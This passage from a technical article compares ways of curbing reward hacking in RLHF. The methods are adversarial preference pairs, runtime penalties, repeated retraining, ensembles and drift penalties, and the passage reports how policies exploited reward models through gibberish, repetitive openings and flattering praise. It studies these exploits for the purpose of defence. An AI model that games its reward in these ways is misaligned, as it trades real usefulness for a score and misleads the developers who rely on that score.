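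| Pairs added | About 1,000 | About 15,000 |
| Rounds of repair | Two | One |
| Accuracy before and after | 83.29% → 83.99% (RewardBench) | 78.48% → 78.61% (own test set) |
| Main measure of quality | Gold reward model, or judges of single responses | A benchmark of whole conversations |
| Result | Two to three times as many steps before decline | Quality still rises and then falls |

In both cases accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have expected neither repair to make much difference, but Adv-RM did. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs resist optimisation equally well, but they trained all their reward models on the same kind of pair. These repairs added pairs that are rare in an ordinary test set.

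The two studies also asked different questions. Bukharin and colleagues measured how long a policy could train before its responses got worse, while Baldo and colleagues tested whether the decline came back at all. A repair that delayed hacking without preventing it could produce both results. Comparing the number of training steps can't show whether this happened, because the steps weren't equivalent. Both experiments ran for a few hundred steps at most, but Baldo and colleagues used 512 responses per step and a learning rate twice as high, so their policy probably changed more per step.

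A more fundamental difference is the kind of mistake. Gibberish and missing punctuation are faults in a single response, so a preference pair can show them clearly. An opening "Okay" is harmless once and becomes a problem only when most replies have it. A pair that rejects such a reply labels it as worse than the other one, which may be false. The rejected reply might be kinder and more useful apart from one stacked question. Many of the 15,000 pairs could therefore be ambiguous or mislabelled, and no psychologist chose between the two replies. Adv-RM's labels had a better basis, because people mostly agreed that the rejected responses were worse.

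The Adv-RM paper contains a similar contrast. When Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times as long as was useful, people judged only 18–24% of the resulting responses to be successful attacks. Many of the others were good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Judges who see one response at a time may not notice that the same quirk recurs across responses. MindEval is better suited to detecting this repetition, because one of its five criteria covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. With the original reward model, scores on that criterion fell from 3.29 to 2.52, far more than on any other. If the Adv-RM policies had become repetitive in a similar way, the human judges could have missed some of the repetition.

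Both methods also used the old reward model to help pick the chosen responses, which can pass its errors on to the new one. The risk seems greater for Dynalize, because its chosen responses came from a policy already in training and had to score in the top quarter under the old model. A habit that the old model overrated, but that nobody had yet written a penalty for, would be common among them. Praise for "really useful" observations could have entered the new data this way. Adv-RM took its chosen responses from the starting model, which had not yet been trained to raise the reward, and required only an above-average score.

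Adversarial pairs can probably slow reward hacking when the exploits are obvious in a single response, but one round of repair is probably not enough when the exploits are patterns spread over many responses. A better comparison would test both repairs on the same policy and task, have people choose the preferred responses, and measure when the decline begins.

### Repairing in rounds

One round of repair may fail because the policy simply moves on to the next weakness. The obvious answer is to keep repairing, as developers do when they collect on-policy data in rounds. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d from its starting point in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, the final gain is

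d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10 (invented values), one reward model gives a gain of 3.1 and four give 7.3. Each doubling of k adds 2.1, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The formula fails when k is large enough that the stages are too short for the curve to apply.

They did not test this prediction, which describes a different procedure from the repairs above. In the formula, each reward model guides the policy for only a short distance before another replaces it. In the Dynalize test, one repaired reward model guided a complete new training run. Its failure therefore doesn't show that frequent replacement would fail too, but it casts some doubt on the idea that each new reward model starts fresh.

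Adv-RM's second round helped, and later rounds added little. That may mean that the reward model had become hard to exploit, or only that this particular attack had stopped finding new weaknesses. Like other methods based on disagreement, Adv-RM can't find a mistake that both reward models make.

### Ensembles, drift penalties and changing penalties

Several methods are designed to limit reward hacking without changing the preference data. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses their average, or the average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose three models score a response 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, and subtracting the standard deviation of 2 lowers the reward to −1. To get a high reward, a policy then has to exploit errors in most of the models at once. Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier research found ensembles slow reward hacking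 but don't prevent it. In their own tests on human preference data, both versions were less stable than Adv-RM.

They also show that the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial ones. Extreme disagreement is a good sign that something is wrong, but moderate disagreement is mostly noise, and subtracting it adds that noise to the policy's reward. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for finding training pairs than for adjusting rewards.

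In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on drift acted only as a form of early stopping. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A drift penalty can therefore prevent a decline in gold reward, but someone still has to know where to stop. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that the limit on drift should rise only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Larger policies may need closer monitoring. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not hack more than one with 1.2 billion, but in NVIDIA's more recent experience with *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, larger policies do exploit reward models more.

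Developers can also penalise a known weakness directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a fixed correction for length to methods such as DPO. The correction changed the balance between quality and drift but did not reduce the decline in quality, and may have made it worse. Length was only one of the things the policies could exploit.

Dynalize, by contrast, adds to its list of penalties during training. It raised the peak MindEval score from 3.69 to 3.92 and the average near the end of training from 3.39 to 3.84. In creative writing, the average near the end rose from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations and also gave Dynalize higher scores at the end. The improvement over preference data alone is clearer here than in the retraining test, because the policy and the reward model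 were the same with and without the penalties.

But the language model can only write a penalty for a habit after the habit has shown up in several responses, and each check adds at most one penalty. The method also needs a judge to read every response, and that judge can be wrong. Some habits never went away completely, and the counselling score still fell from its peak of 3.92 to 3.80 by the last step.

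Dynalize also worked with the retrained reward model, and again produced better counselling than the reward model alone. A developer can therefore use both approaches. New pairs can correct faults that are visible in a single response and will recur in later projects, while penalties can deal with habits that appear only during a particular run.
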